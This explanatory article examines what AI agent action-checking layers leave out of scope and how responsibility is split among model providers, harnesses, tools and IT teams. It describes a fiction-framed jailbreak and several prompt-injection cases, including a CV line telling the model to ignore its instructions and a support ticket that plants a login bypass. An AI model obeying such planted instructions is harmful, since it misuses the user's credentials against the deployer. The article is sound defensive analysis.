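# Scope limits of agent safety layers: who handles jailbreaks, network attacks and physical security

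## The parts of an AI agent and who runs them

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, edit a file or submit a form. Since a manipulated agent can do damage where a manipulated chatbot would only give a bad answer, developers put software around the agent to limit what it does. Much of that software is an action-checking layer, which allows, denies or holds for approval each action the agent proposes. The makers of these layers commonly list some threats as "out of scope", meaning that the layer does not defend against them. These are usually jailbreaks of the model, attacks on the network and physical access to the machine, which the makers leave to other parties. Who those parties are, and what they could do about each threat, depends on what the agent consists of and who runs each part.

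### One task, four parts

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 article by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an employee who asks an agent to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks an expense category and submits the claim through the company's system. The system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it might pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If the employee agrees, it reads the policy, changes its plan and continues. Anthropic divides the system behind this process into a model, a harness, tools and an environment.

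The model reads and plans, but it only produces output for other software to use. That output can be plain text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "submit this claim for this amount". Nothing happens in the expense system until other software acts on the request.

That other software is the harness. In the receipts example, it might include an instruction to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu's 2026 report for the United Nations University, describes the loop that a harness runs. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions and the history, sends it to the model, and separates the tool calls in the reply from the ordinary text. It then applies its permission rules to each call, executes the permitted ones, adds the results to the history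 and repeats the process. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands are harnesses in this sense. Developers can build their own with an agent framework such as LangGraph. The permission step is the obvious place for an action-checking layer, though a company can also install one as a separate product between the harness and the tools.

Tools are the services and applications that the model can use through the harness. Without them the agent could read the receipt but not file it. Many agents reach their tools through a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents over a common protocol such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Tools often run on somebody else's machines. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, pointed out that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change the tool's behavior after the customer has approved it, and that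 whatever the tool returns goes straight into the text the model reasons from.

The environment is where the agent runs and what it can reach from there. The same agent can reach different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone. The environment includes the sandbox that confines the agent's programs, the limits on which files it can open, and egress control, which restricts where programs can send data. These limits hold whatever the model attempts, so Anthropic's submission treats the environment as the place where a deployer can contain the failure of any other part. Liu uses "environment" slightly differently, to mean the files, browsers and databases the agent works on. The distinction matters because the machine and the files on it can belong to different organisations.

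### Who runs what

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical split of responsibilities for an agent that runs in a rented data centre. The cloud company hosts the machines, the model provider controls the model, tool providers run their own services, and the application's owner supplies its code and the sensitive data. The paper's example is a financial-compliance application with two agents, one that summarises employee data and one that looks up supporting records. The enterprise wrote the control logic and made a small adjustment to a third party's model. The record-finding agent consults a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations, whose suppliers need not know of each other or of the model provider.

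Five parties are usually involved in building and running an AI agent. The model provider trains and supplies the model. The infrastructure operator runs the machines, the networks and the isolation between programs. The application developer builds the agent from a model, a harness and tools, and the deployer puts it to use and decides what it may access. Tool providers run the services that the agent calls. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, further separates the party that trains a model from the party that serves it to customers, and the maker of an agent framework from the developer who uses it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an association of AI developers, also includes the merchants and websites that an agent visits, which did not choose to take part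 in the system.

One company may hold several of these roles. With Claude Code, Anthropic provides the model and makes the harness, while the laptop that runs the harness belongs to the user or the user's employer. A bank that runs a freely downloadable model on its own servers, inside a harness its staff wrote, holds nearly every role. By contrast, the chip maker NVIDIA observed in a 2026 developer article that customers increasingly choose models, harnesses, policies and the systems that run them independently. A deployer who does this may be the first to run that particular combination.

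### Threats and boundaries

A threat model states what a system protects, from whom, and under what assumptions. Bodea and colleagues give one for Omega, their system for running agents on cloud machines whose operator the customer does not trust. Omega must keep the agents' data secret and unaltered even when the attacker controls the host operating system, the network, the storage and the software that divides one physical machine into many virtual ones. The researchers assume that the special hardware that protects the memory works correctly. They state that Omega does not defend against physical attacks, denial of service, or side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from traces such as timing.

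A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. A public web form is the textbook example, with strangers entering text on one side and the company's database on the other. The receipts task has a less visible trust boundary. When the agent opens the expense policy, text that other employees may be able to edit enters the same prompt as the user's request.

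A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something its training or its provider's safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a user asks for working malware and the model refuses. The user then asks for a scene in a novel whose hero types out the program line by line, and the model writes the malware. The attacker here is the user, who gets around the model provider's rules.

In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. Someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.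 The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. The Frontier Model Forum also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user types the malicious text, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Agents make the planted, indirect kind much more dangerous because they read so much text that their users did not write.

The title of David C's article refers to an older attack in which a stranger types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack with a kind of query in which the database never treats the input as a command. Current language models have no equivalent protection. Developers can label outside text or train the model to give it less weight, but the model still uses everything in the prompt to predict the next token (a fragment of text), and no security boundary separates instructions from data.

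### The cloud's division of labour, and why an agent strains it

Companies that rent out computing already divide security work using a shared responsibility model, a table or document that lists which party secures each part of a jointly run system. A standard example is the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS handles "security of the cloud", from the host operating system down to the physical security of the buildings, and the customer handles "security in the cloud", meaning its own data, applications and settings. The division depends on the product. A customer who rents a virtual server must patch that server's operating system and configure its firewall. If the customer only rents file storage, AWS looks after the operating system too, and the customer manages the data and decides who gets access. Both parties do some jobs, such as patching, where AWS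 patches its infrastructure and customers patch what they install on it.

This scheme fits agents less well, partly because agents involve more parties. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) argues that a split between one provider and one customer leaves out model suppliers and platforms built from several vendors' products. Newer schemes, including CoSAI's own and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), therefore name more roles.

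Adding rows to the table does not remove the other difficulty, which *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Much of ordinary access control checks whether a caller has the right to make a request, and an agent does. It sends valid requests, with genuine credentials, to services that its user is entitled to use, but a stranger may have determined what those requests contain. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

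The confused deputy problem is older than language models, but agents change its form. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that the hostile request used to arrive as an explicit call to a program and now arrives as a passage in an email or a document. The deputy is now a model whose decisions vary with the wording of its prompt, while older deputies followed fixed code. The chain of callers is also longer. In a conventional application, a user logs in and makes a request, so the caller's identity is clear. CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026 the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking* contrasts this with a request that passes through an agent and one or more tool servers before it reaches its target, each of which makes decisions on the original caller's behalf.

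Existing guidance on security incidents fits such cases badly. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic noted that the US government's definition of an incident depends on whether conduct was "without lawful authority", and that the accompanying advice on detection focuses on unauthorised access, stolen credentials and unusual traffic. Anthropic was concerned there with agents that pursue the wrong goal within their permissions, without anyone having attacked them. An agent that follows a stranger's planted instructions can look the same from the outside.

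### A support ticket with instructions in it

Suppose a software company lets customers report faults through a public form that turns each report into a support ticket. A developer there asks a coding agent to fix the fault in one ticket. The harness runs on the developer's laptop, and the company's IT department manages the laptop and the office network. The model runs at its provider. The agent fetches the ticket through a tool server that the ticketing company operates, and the finished code goes to a code host, a separate service that stores the company's software.

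The ticket describes a real bug. Further down, its author has added that a proper fix must also make the login page accept a certain test account without a password. The agent treats this as part of the job, so it fixes the bug, changes the login page, and uploads both changes with the developer's credential.

Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a 2026 guide for heads of security, describes a spectrum from agents that do one thing through a narrow account of their own to agents that work under the credential of the person using them. Coding agents are often near the second end. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, reports that many developers let such agents act without asking for approval, so the agents work with the developer's full permissions.

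Researchers have described similar attacks on real products. In June 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* covered work by the security firm Tenet on an attack that plants commands in error reports collected by Sentry, a monitoring service. A coding agent that requests unresolved errors from Sentry receives the commands along with the genuine reports and cannot tell which errors came from a real crash. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Microsoft's code-hosting and work-tracking service could make agents read sensitive data with a developer's permissions.

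In the ticket example, each part handles a different fragment of the event:

| Part, and who runs it | What reaches it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model (model provider) | One prompt with the developer's request and the ticket's text in it | An enforced boundary between the two |
| Harness (developer's laptop) | An instruction from the model to edit two files and upload them | Proof that the developer wanted both edits |
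| Tool server (ticketing company) | A request to read a ticket, with a valid token | What the agent will do after reading it |
| Code host (hosting company) | An upload under the developer's credential | Any sign of the ticket, or of its author |
| Network (IT department) | An encrypted connection to a service the company uses every day | The content of the upload |

The token in the third row is a string of characters that proves a program has permission to make a request. Under OAuth 2.1, a widely used standard for such tokens, the receiving server confirms that the token is valid and covers the kind of access requested. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that the protection goes no further than this check, which still passes when an attacker's text has induced a correctly identified agent to misuse its access.

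When an agent acts with a user's credentials, the services it calls cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) calls this "attribution failure." The code host's log will show that the developer changed the login page, even though the agent did it.

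## What it means to put a threat out of scope

In the ticket example, the model provider, the harness maker, the ticketing company and the IT department could each publish a threat model that leaves the planted login change to somebody else, and each might have good reasons. "Out of scope" can mean quite different things, so to judge these threat models, a deployer needs to know what each party commits to when it excludes a threat.

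An exclusion narrows the protection defined in a component's threat model. It may exclude an attacker's ability, such as control of the administrator account, or a property, such as the secrecy of data that passes through the component. If an excluded event causes harm, that harm does not count as a failure of the component. An exclusion does not imply that the event is unlikely or that anyone else prevents it.

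Some excluded threats also put the protections that remain in scope at risk. An attacker with the administrator account can switch off an action-checking layer, which removes every protection it offered. Denial of service, where an attacker overloads a system until it stops working, does less harm if the layer fails closed, blocking all actions when it breaks, than if it fails open and lets them through.

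*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) requires an internet standard to state which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)". A standard that relies on a lower layer for security must also specify what protection that layer is expected to provide and what properties the combined system then has, rather than just tell readers to run the protocol over something secure.

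### Four meanings of the phrase

A threat can be out of scope because another party handles it, because the authors assume it won't happen, because they accept the damage, or because they never thought of it. The threat model of Apache Magpie (2026) covers all four cases. Magpie is a set of agent instructions and tools that open-source maintainers use to handle security reports, code review and releases.

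Magpie configures the harness's sandbox and relies on it, but leaves flaws in the sandbox for the harness's vendor to fix. Its threat model assumes that the maintainer who reviews the agent's work acts in good faith, and no party is responsible for ensuring this. The threat model adds that any defence fails if an assumption it rests on is false. The project also accepts that when the agent publishes the fix for a security hole before the official announcement, a skilled reader may work out the hole from the fix. The maintainers can only keep the time between the fix and the announcement short.

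Magpie has a category called "MODEL-GAP" for threats that nobody considered. A bug report that matches no promise and no exclusion goes there, and the maintainers must escalate it instead of closing it. An unconsidered threat isn't an exclusion, since nobody has declared anything about it, but a short list of exclusions can make the two hard to tell apart. Aegis (2026), a Python library that checks agents' actions, lists the user's application code, the AI models and the hosting as out of scope, without giving a reason or naming a responsible party for any of them. A deployer can't tell whether its developers expect the model provider to stop jailbreaks or hope that none occur.

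The reason a threat is out of scope affects what the deployer should do next. If the maker names another party as responsible, that party can supply evidence that it handles the threat. If the maker relies on an assumption, the deployer needs to check it against the actual deployment. If the maker has accepted the risk, the deployer may not be able to do the same.

### What three products exclude

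grith's *The threat model* covers a Linux program that supervises coding agents. Whenever the agent, or anything it starts, asks the operating system to open a file, connect to a server or launch a program, grith scores the request. It then allows the request, refuses it or holds it for approval. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that takes requests through chat applications such as WhatsApp and can run commands on its owner's machine. Together with Magpie, they show how differently projects with similar worries can draw the line.

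grith, Apache Magpie and OpenClaw all exclude an attacker who already controls the machine. grith lists a compromised user account, root access (Linux's administrator account), flaws in the kernel (the core of the operating system), physical access and disk theft. It recommends encrypting the disk to address the last two. Apache Magpie makes maintainers responsible for protecting their workstations against physical access and compromised accounts. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats anyone who can change the assistant's configuration on its host as a trusted operator.

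The projects disagree about whether to trust the model provider. Apache Magpie treats the provider as trusted, leaves its infrastructure and data handling to the provider's own threat model, and excludes a malicious provider. grith excludes attacks on the connection to the provider with the remark "That is TLS's job" (TLS is the standard protocol that encrypts a connection and verifies the server's identity). The same page also lists a hostile provider and an intercepted connection among the attackers grith is built for. These statements are compatible because they concern different effects of an attack. grith does nothing to stop someone who intercepts the connection from reading the prompts, but if that person feeds the agent bad instructions, grith still scores whatever the agent then tries to do.

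They differ most on prompt injection, the main attack grith is meant for. OpenClaw's maintainers close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking for approval, so an injected command may not need to get past anything. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* still rates direct prompt injection as a critical risk, and names SECURITY.md as the authority on which reports count as vulnerabilities. One copy of that file hosted outside the project excludes prompt injection attacks outright, while another excludes only those that don't also get past a policy, a login or a sandbox.

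OpenClaw also treats installations shared by people who don't trust each other, or exposed to the public internet, as out of scope. Whoever runs it has to handle those risks. Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, advises users to add access controls outside OpenClaw, for example by using the chat platform's settings to restrict who can post in a channel.

Even careful authors can write exclusions that are too broad. The maintainers of Apache Magpie tested a draft of their threat model against about 40 past issues. Three of the draft's clauses would have dismissed problems that the project had fixed. One clause listed the framework's development tools as unsupported, although one of those tools had followed links to files outside its sandbox.

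### Four grounds, and a case against each

Makers of action-checking layers usually defend excluding a threat on one of four grounds: the layer can't control it, the layer can't detect it, another party can handle it more easily, or an attacker who could carry it out has already defeated the layer. All four can be good reasons, but each fails in some cases.

The most natural excuse for putting a threat out of scope is lack of control over it. Apache Magpie's maintainers can't repair a vendor's sandbox or inspect a provider's servers, so a promise about either would be worth little. They can still control how much depends on the provider by choosing what to send it. Where a task uses Magpie's redaction tool, the tool replaces third parties' personal details with identifiers before the text reaches the model. A separate check stops the task if the project hasn't approved that model for private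 mail.

OpenClaw's exclusion of public exposure is a harder case because the project chooses the default settings, even though it can't stop people from connecting an assistant to the open internet. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine. The ready-made container images accept outside connections and come with instructions to add authentication. A user who keeps the container default and misses those instructions is exposed partly because of OpenClaw's choice.

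When a保护 layer "can't see" a threat, the real reason may be that looking for it would add too much overhead. grith's *Limitations* explains that grith never sees the contents of files or network traffic because it doesn't intercept the system calls that read and write data. Programs make these calls so often that intercepting them would interrupt a single start of Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript, hundreds of thousands of times. That tradeoff is reasonable, but a different product could make another one. A layer can also block what it can't inspect. grith refuses one form of internet address lookup altogether because the query travels in calls that grith doesn't intercept.

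Cost is a good reason to leave control of outbound traffic to a cloud company, because it already runs the network and can filter traffic for every program at once. But the company may not offer the filter. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) compares three cloud services for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Microsoft's and Google's services can restrict a program to internet hosts listed by name, though Microsoft charges extra for this. Amazon's built-in network rules can't, so the customer has to install other software or force the traffic through a proxy. Putting outbound traffic out of scope could therefore be sound on Google's cloud but leave that traffic without a host filter on Amazon's.

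The remaining argument for excluding a threat is that the attacker has already won. This argument is strong when the excluded access lets the attacker turn the layer off, but weaker for protections that can outlast the layer. Aegis, for example, keeps a log in which each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, which makes tampering detectable. An attacker with root access could rewrite the whole chain, so the documentation recommends sending copies of the log to another system. The attacker would still control the machine, but investigators would have a record of how the attack happened. Rescorla and Korver make a similar exception for cases where one compromised machine would endanger many others. In their view, designers of internet protocols generally ignore physical attack but should consider it for a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the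 identity of websites.

This reason for exclusion also fails when an attacker has an easier way to get the supposedly decisive access. The copies of OpenClaw's policy exclude reports that require write access to the assistant's local files, including its memory files. That access is hard for an outsider to get by breaking into the machine. But an agent that keeps a memory may write to those files itself, so an attacker who can get the agent to read a message may be able to change them without ever logging in. Podala Narasimha lists planted text that enters an agent's long-term memory and influences later sessions as a separate threat.

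### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists have a precise way to describe a component that works only under certain conditions. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a component has a contract with two parts: an assumption A about its surroundings, and a guarantee G that it will meet if A holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to agents' tool calls. If B is the set of everything the component can do, the component meets its contract when

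B ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

An agent meets its contract if everything it can do either satisfies the guarantee or happens while the assumption is false. In the paper's example, an agent that issues refunds assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies a false limit, the agent can pay out far too much and still meet its contract.

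An exclusion works as an assumption. When grith's makers exclude kernel flaws, they promise to score the agent's system calls provided the kernel is sound. That promise can be true and still be useless to someone whose kernel has a flaw.

In a system with several components, each component's assumption must follow from the other components' guarantees and whatever has been established about the outside world. Together, the guarantees must provide the protection that the deployer wants. Even if every assumption is backed by a guarantee, the reasoning can fail if it is circular. Suppose a layer guarantees that the agent can't change the operating system's settings, provided that the operating system protects the layer's files. The operating system protects those files, provided that nobody changes its settings. If either guarantee fails, the other can fail too, so someone has to show that both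 hold at the start and that neither can fail first.

Some assumptions have no program to enforce them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that a proof relates a system to a model of that system, but never the model to the world. The paper therefore asks which of the remaining assumptions the parties accept, who takes responsibility for them and what happens if they fail. In Apache Magpie, the maintainer is supposed to read every proposed change before approving it. A maintainer who approves everything unread turns the supervised agent into an autonomous one, which Magpie explicitly puts out of scope.

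### Three components, four threats and one gap

Suppose the company in the ticket example relies on its model provider, an action-checking layer on the developer's laptop, and its IT department. The table gives an invented but plausible threat model for each. "Covers" means the party takes responsibility for the threat, even if its defence sometimes fails.

| Threat | Model provider | Action-checking layer | IT department |
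|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks the model to get malware | Covers: trains the model to refuse and screens requests | Excludes: assumes the provider's safeguards | Excludes: assumes the provider's safeguards |
| The agent deletes a shared folder | Excludes: assumes the deployer limits the agent's actions | Covers: holds deletions for approval | Excludes: assumes that software on the laptop checks the agent's actions |
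| A thief takes the laptop | Excludes: assumes the owner protects it | Excludes: assumes an encrypted disk | Covers: encrypts the disk |
| The agent uploads a file containing a password to the code host | Excludes: assumes the deployer limits what the agent can send | Excludes: checks the destination, assumes the network inspects the contents | Excludes: checks the destination, assumes that software on the laptop inspects the contents |

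Each column makes sense by itself. The layer in this example can detect where an upload is going, and its makers expect a company network to scan outgoing data. The IT department sees only an encrypted connection to an approved service, so it expects something on the laptop to inspect the file before encryption. The model provider can't know which files the company considers secret. In the first three rows, one party guarantees what the others assume. In the last row, no party guarantees that the file is inspected, though all three assume that somebody inspects it.

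Real products have limits that could combine in this way. grith doesn't inspect the contents of an upload, although it treats outgoing connections as more suspicious after the agent has opened a sensitive file. Apache Magpie's outgoing traffic filter checks only which host a program contacts, and the project warns that data can still leave through an allowed host such as github.com.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) argues that an agent needs at least four kinds of safety layer: a well-trained model, a check on each action before it runs, a sandbox, and a review of completed runs. It argues that leaving out any of them creates a gap. But a company could install all four and still have the gap in the password row, because that gap comes from what each layer's makers expect of the others.

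Podala Narasimha matches ten threats to defences across a whole system, in a table with seven technical layers and a further layer for approvals and budgets. Every threat has at least two layers against it, and at least one main control outside the agent's own process. The table is based on argument, not on measurements of how often attacks succeed. Its single author could also make the columns fit together, whereas columns written by several organisations may never be compared. Data can still leave the company by one route, because the agent has to reach the model, and whatever enters the prompt therefore goes to the model provider.

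### Where a function belongs

If several parties could inspect the upload, which of them should? *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a similar choice for computer networks. Its end-to-end argument is that a network can't completely and correctly provide a function that requires the knowledge and help of the application at the ends of a connection, though a partial version in the network may improve performance.

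"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses the main example of moving a file from one computer to another without damage. The disk may return wrong data, a program may miscopy it, the network may lose or alter part of it, or either computer may crash. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these dangers. The application can catch them all by reading the finished copy back from the second computer's disk, calculating a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and comparing it with the original's. If the checksums differ, it sends the file again. With this check, a more reliable network reduces retries but doesn't make the final result more correct.

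The paper also describes a case at M.I.T. in which programmers left the job to the network. The network checked data on each hop between gateways, the computers that linked its parts, so the programmers assumed that it delivered data reliably from end to end. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. Their owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand.

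For agents, the argument supports the IT department's decision not to judge whether an upload is what the developer wanted. That depends on the request, the ticket and the code, which aren't visible from the network. Such a check belongs closer to the harness, the tool or the user. The argument gives much less support for excluding a threat from a layer near the application because a lower layer handles it. TLS, for example, protects data only between the two ends of an encrypted connection. If the harness connects to a company proxy that decrypts the traffic and stores it carelessly, the prompts can leak even though TLS worked as designed.

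The end-to-end argument also doesn't justify removing controls from the network. Saltzer and colleagues allow that a network might encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving user or program from deliberately sending out information. In that case the designer distrusts one of the ends. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions is such a program, which is a good reason to keep some egress control where the agent can't change it. Moors, in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, also treats trust as an important criterion for deciding where to put a function.

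"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" (1984) calls its argument a guideline and warns that designers must identify the ends carefully. If they treat the agent as an end and ask it to confirm that an action is safe, they put the check in the part that an attacker can most easily manipulate. The user and the service that receives the request are better choices for the ends.

Errors in file transfer are easier to fix than errors in many agent actions, because a program can send a damaged file again. If an agent uploads a password, for example, a check that finds it afterward is too late. This is a reason to check some actions in more than one place before they take effect. Podala Narasimha does this for requests that would shut down a service by reducing it to zero running copies. Both the gateway between the agent and its tools and the cluster's control software refuse these requests. The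 gateway has more information about the task, while the control software also blocks an agent that uses a stolen token to bypass the gateway.

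## What a layer that checks an agent's actions can and cannot see

An action-checking layer receives the tool name and arguments for each call the model requests. These are enough to recognise some harmful actions but not others, which limits what the layer's makers can reasonably promise.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a good case study because its developers document its limits in unusual detail. Microsoft (2026) released it as open-source software in April. Developers add it to agents they build with LangGraph, Microsoft's own Agent Framework or one of many other kits. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's review written after version 4.1, notes that Microsoft still calls its releases a public preview.

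### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a company's support agent has one tool for reading the customer database and another for posting messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. An employee asks the agent about a customer. The model proposes calling the database tool with a query as the argument.

Without the toolkit, the harness would pass this request straight to the tool. The toolkit adds middleware, code that the framework runs between receiving a request and carrying it out. The middleware intercepts the request and sends it to a policy engine.

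The policy engine checks the call against rules the company has written. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, gives an example with three rules: the agent may not write data, it may make at most 100 calls a minute, and two people must approve any deletion within 30 minutes. The engine can also run a classifier that tries to recognise dangerous aims, such as destroying data, however the request is phrased.

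The engine then allows the call, denies it or holds it for approval. If it allows the call, the tool runs, and the toolkit can check the result against further rules before the model reads it. The toolkit also adds an entry to a tamper-evident log like the one in Aegis.

Microsoft's descriptions of the toolkit's log seem inconsistent. An April article lists "execution outcome" among the things recorded, but *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, Microsoft's list of what the toolkit doesn't do, states that the log records attempts and not outcomes. Its example is a web service that reports success but returns out-of-date data. The log correctly shows that the toolkit allowed the call and that it ran, but the agent didn't get what it needed. The two descriptions are compatible if "outcome" only means that the tool responded.

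Version 5.0 will use a new policy engine that checks at more points. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines eight such points, including just before and after each call to the model. The engine can also return a warning or a changed version of the data, for example with a name blacked out. It only returns a verdict, which the software around the agent has to carry out.

### What the timings measure

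Microsoft reports that a policy check takes under 0.1 milliseconds, counting only the time to evaluate the rules. For a single agent running in the same process as the toolkit, Microsoft gives this as the full overhead, which is very small compared with the time a model takes to respond.

The overhead is larger in a distributed deployment, where agents on different machines send each other messages. Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds for each exchange that the toolkit governs. Verifying a cryptographic signature takes 1 to 3 milliseconds, and crossing the network takes 1 to 10. The first time two agents communicate, they also need a handshake of 10 to 50 milliseconds. Later exchanges between the same two agents don't need the handshake, so by these figures they should take less than 15 milliseconds.

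Neither figure includes the time a person takes to approve an action. The figures also don't measure how often the engine decides correctly, which depends on the rules and the information it receives.

### Two permitted actions and a leak

The support agent's two tools come from Microsoft's own example of what the toolkit misses. The company's policy allows the agent to read the database, because it needs customer records to answer questions, and to post on Slack, because staff want updates there. If the agent reads the customer list and posts it to a public channel, the toolkit checks, allows and logs both calls, as the policy requires.

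Let P(a) be true if the policy allows action a. A layer that judges each call separately allows a sequence of n actions whenever

P(a₁) and P(a₂) and … and P(aₙ)

Here, a₁ is reading the list and a₂ is posting it. Each is acceptable without the other, so forbidding either one would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from doing part of its job. The decision about whether to allow a₂ therefore has to depend on whether the agent has already done a₁.

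As a partial remedy, Microsoft suggests searching outgoing messages for text patterns typical of personal data. This suits card numbers, which have a fixed format. It would work less well for a list of company names, or if the agent described the customers in its own words. Another suggestion is to cap the number of tool calls. A cap would slow down an agent that copied the database one record at a time, but this leak takes only two calls.

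Ordinary access control has the same weakness. In an article on the new policy engine, Microsoft gives the example of a Slack token that is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The new engine can use earlier tool calls in its decisions, but it doesn't store them between checks. The harness has to supply the history each time, and if a developer leaves it out, the engine checks the current call without that context.

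Another toolkit feature, described in Siddique's *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (2026), might help. An agent declares a plan, a person or another system approves it, and the toolkit then compares each action with the plan. The limitations page still lists this feature as future work, although Siddique published code for it in May.

A declared plan would expose the leak if the agent had planned only to read the database. But a support agent would often have a good reason to plan both a database query and a Slack message, so the approver would see nothing odd. Even if the action were unplanned, the setting in Siddique's code sample would lower the agent's trust score and raise an alert but let the action proceed, so the customer list would still become public.

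Siddique also shows how to set limits for a group of agents. If three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls within a minute, they exceed a shared limit of 100 even though none does so alone. A shared limit catches sequences that are harmful because of their volume, but the harm in the customer list example doesn't come from volume.

### Documents and credentials

The toolkit also doesn't track where an agent's knowledge came from. In another of Microsoft's examples, an agent finds a confidential personnel document through a permitted search and summarises it in a permitted Slack message. The toolkit has no record of who was entitled to read the document, so it can't detect that the summary has reached the wrong people. It doesn't check whether a retrieved document is genuine or current either.

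A similar problem arises when credentials outlast the task they were issued for. Suppose an agent receives an email token for one task and then starts another that doesn't involve email. The toolkit can block the email tool during the second task, but it doesn't track or revoke the token, so an attacker who takes control of the agent then also gets access to the email account. Microsoft recommends short-lived credentials from a separate secrets manager.

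Microsoft has since announced a more direct answer, Dynamic Permissions, which give an agent the authority it needs for an approved task and can expire when the task ends (Help Net Security, *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray*, October 2026). These would remove the leftover email token, but they wouldn't stop the support agent's leak, because that agent's task requires access to both the database and Slack.

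### Limiting an injection without detecting it

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* includes prompt injection among the threats it addresses. It lists policy checks, approvals, containment and alerts about unusual behaviour as controls. But the limitations page says the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning.

Both statements can be true because the threat model covers injection that "causes unsafe tool execution". A rule against deleting files blocks a deletion whether the model proposed it because of a planted instruction, a misunderstanding or a request from the user. The toolkit therefore limits what an injection can do, even though it does not detect the injection.

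How much this helps depends on the policy. In the earlier ticket example, a stranger uses a bug report to persuade a coding agent to weaken the login page. If the company's policy requires approval for any change to the login code, the layer holds the planted change for a person to review. If the policy lets the agent edit any file in the project, the layer allows the change. An attacker who can achieve their aim through permitted actions doesn't have to get past the layer. *Information-flow control*, an article by Microsoft researchers, gives designers the rule of thumb that an attacker with a prompt injection can get an agent to do anything a user can.

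The toolkit scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and it can also check tool results. But in its April article, Microsoft rated the toolkit's coverage of attacks that redirect an agent mid-task as partial and listed deeper detection as future work. A deployer might therefore use these scans to catch known tricks and rely on the policy to limit the damage from the rest. Whether the model follows injected instructions depends mostly on how its provider trained it.

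### When no rules are loaded

If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policy files, the engine allows every action. Microsoft warns that the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". The toolkit blocks an action if an error occurs during the policy check, but it doesn't treat an empty set of rules as an error. Microsoft also notes that its Agent Framework runs every tool without the user's approval unless the developer requires approval. An agent with both products installed and neither configured would have no check on its actions.

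Smaller mistakes can have similar effects. In an article on the toolkit's other safeguards, Microsoft describes a typo in a policy file that silently disables every deny rule. A rule that blocks a tool by name also stops working if someone registers the same tool under a different name.

Microsoft's answer is strict mode, which denies any action that no rule explicitly allows. A renamed tool then doesn't run, and a missing policy file stops the agent from working, which somebody will quickly notice. But developers have to write a rule for everything the agent needs to do, and they may be tempted to write broad ones. Microsoft's threat model lists valid but overly permissive policies as a remaining risk. Strict mode also doesn't prevent the customer-list leak, because the company has explicitly allowed both actions.

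### The reference monitor test

Computer security's classic test for components that decide what programs may access comes from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. Anderson called such a component a reference monitor and gave it three requirements: every access must go through it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

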